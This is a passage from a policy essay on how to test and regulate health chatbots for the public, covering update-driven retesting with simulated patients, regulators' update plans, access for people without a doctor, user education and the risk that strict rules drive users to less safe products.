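Frequent updates are a more serious problem. A trial with 2,000 people takes months, and the developer may replace the model before the trial ends. Small changes can also affect a model's answers a great deal. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro about the same asthma case 50 times. It recommended emergency care in all 25 answers it wrote in ordinary prose, but in none of the 25 where it had to choose a letter. An update that changes the form of the answers could therefore invalidate an earlier test.

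Developers can use simulated patients to check each update quickly. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) ran 10 models through the same 1,200 scenarios. Each model had tools to book appointments or manage prescriptions, and talked to an AI that played a patient. Pass rates on triage ranged from 32% to 88%. Many models did the administrative task a patient asked for without checking whether the patient needed urgent care. The leading models failed on clinical safety in 1–3% of cases, and a benchmark of this size could detect an update that raised the rate from 1% to 3%.

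A simulated patient is useful only if it makes the mistakes that real ones make. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes a safety test for mental health chatbots, reports that an early version of its simulated users was too direct and forthcoming. Clinicians now rate how realistic the simulated users are. *SIM-UT* (2026) instead bases its simulated users on people who use existing triage chatbots. A developer could also run the simulation on the chatbot version it tested in the 2,000-person trial. If the simulated patients omit the same facts and abandon the conversation at the same points as the real ones, the developer has some reason to trust them to test the next update.

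The developer could then run every update through the simulation. It would repeat the usability test with real people if the results got noticeably worse, if the answers changed in length or layout, or if the product gained a new use or group of users. Only a major change, such as removing the fixed emergency message, would require a new comparison trial.

Regulators already accept part of this approach for medical devices. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the FDA can approve a plan for future updates in advance, as long as the updates stay within set limits. The MHRA has promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by the end of December 2026. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the MHRA has also opened a new phase of AI Airlock,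 its programme for trying out regulatory methods, which will focus on monitoring after release. Setting limits on updates is harder for a general model, because its developer often can't predict how an update will change the model's medical answers.

### People who have nobody to ask

Longer testing delays access for people who have no doctor. Rowe (2026), in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, argues that critics treat potential mistakes as a reason to reject AI but not as a reason to reject ordinary care. He puts the rate of diagnostic error in primary care at 10–15%, and points out that delays in care also kill people. According to Rowe, one in seven people in the UK use chatbots instead of seeing their family doctor, a quarter of them because of waiting times.

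Rowe is right that the comparison should be with the care people actually get, which is why the trial above includes people without the chatbot. But the error rate he gives for doctors isn't directly comparable with a chatbot's, because a family doctor can examine the patient, arrange a test and correct a wrong diagnosis at the next visit. His survey figures also suggest that three-quarters of the people who chose a chatbot over their doctor had a reason other than waiting times. For many of them, a fair comparison would include the appointment they could have had.

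The argument about delay is weakest for products that people already use. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the paper on the UK trial, cites surveys in which one in six US adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. Developers can run the usability test and the trial on these chatbots while people keep using them. If a test reveals a serious fault, they can fix the affected part while the rest stays available.

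Testing delays a new product, but a staged release shortens the wait. The company could offer the first places to people without a doctor, who have the most to gain. Their results would also test the main argument for the release, that the chatbot helps people who would otherwise get no advice. Clinicians should still monitor their use at first, since these people are the least likely to have anyone else who would notice a mistake.

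### Better design or better-informed users?

Restricting access would be unnecessary if developers could fix how chatbots talk with users. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a blog post from the American Academy of Family Physicians, says chatbots will have to get much better at asking about facts that patients don't realise are relevant. The Fitbit study supports this, because every version that interviewed the user was more accurate than the ordinary chat.

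However, a developer can't assume a plausible change will work. In CARE-BENCH, most models instructed to be brief and safe still gave advice when they should have asked a question. The developer can use the evidence package to find out whether a new design works, and if it does, there is no reason to withhold it from the public.

Others would rather teach the public. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, written for Patient Safety Learning, Flashman (2026), the organisation's chief digital officer, argues that the public needs this teaching because people will use chatbots anyway and the UK trial found that much of the trouble arose in the conversation. Participants at the organisation's October workshops reported that patients ask chatbots about symptoms, prepare for appointments with them, and use them to write complaints and question their treatment.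 Flashman accepts, however, that the National Health Service has no obvious mandate to teach people how to use commercial products.

He also raises a privacy problem that better answers would not solve. In 2016, the health service in England abandoned a programme to join up patient records after up to 1.5 million people had registered to opt out. He suspects that many of the same people now paste their test results and medicines into commercial chatbots without asking who will see them.

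According to BMJ Future Health (2026), Flashman cited a Canadian Medical Association survey and said that patients who had followed AI's advice were five times as likely to be harmed as other patients. A survey like this can't show that the advice caused the harm, because people who follow a chatbot's advice may be more ill to begin with or have nobody else to ask.

One advantage of education over product testing is that it helps people with every chatbot, including untested ones. It could be as simple as teaching people to list their illnesses and medicines in the first message, to ask what would make the problem urgent, and to call an ambulance before opening the app if someone can't breathe. Digital Health Insights describes one such effort, a Health Chatbot Users' Guide, for which patient advocates, clinicians and technologists are trying to agree on the best and worst uses.

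But teaching only instructs the user, which is the weakest kind of control. Twenty hours of training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from flawed advice, and a public campaign would give most people a few minutes at best. People who are frightened, in pain or confused may also forget what they have learned. The UK trial did not test whether a lesson would help, but a developer or health service could easily do so by giving half the chatbot users in the comparison trial a two-minute lesson beforehand. Even if the lesson worked, it would not reach everyone, so the product would still have to be safe enough for people without it.

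An eClinicalMedicine editorial quoted by Pakenham-Walsh proposes publicity campaigns and disclaimers until better products and regulation arrive. This order is sensible, provided developers don't treat the campaigns as a reason to delay designing better products.

### When strict rules drive people elsewhere

Strict rules for public products could make people less safe by pushing them towards products with fewer safeguards. If a chatbot asks eight questions, requires proof of age and refuses to discuss doses, some users will switch to one that simply answers. They may also download an open-weight model and use it with no company watching for danger signs.

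Whether the rules reduce harm overall depends on how many users leave because of them. Suppose that, before the rules, 2% of consultations with a chatbot end in a seriously unsafe decision. The rules cut this to 1%, but users who leave switch to a product with a rate of 4%. If a share *s* of users leave, the overall rate is 1% × (1 − *s*) + 4% × *s*, which exceeds the original 2% if more than a third leave. If the rules cut the first product's rate only to 1.8%, that threshold falls to about 9%.

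These numbers are invented, and a real estimate would need data on where people go when they leave. Developers can collect some of that data during the limited release by asking people who abandon a conversation what they did next. Still, the calculation suggests that a rule with a small safety benefit is worthwhile only if users barely notice it.

Users would not notice most of the evidence package, because a trial before release adds no questions or refusals to the product. The developer has to pay for it, and a trial with 2,000 people is a trivial expense for OpenAI but a large one for a small company with a carefully designed product. If small companies gave up, users would have fewer good alternatives. A regulator could avoid this by requiring only the usability test while a product has few users, and the larger trial once it reaches, say, a million users.

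The rules should also depend on what people use a product for, regardless of what its developer claims. Otherwise, a developer could comply just by dropping the word "health" from the product's name.
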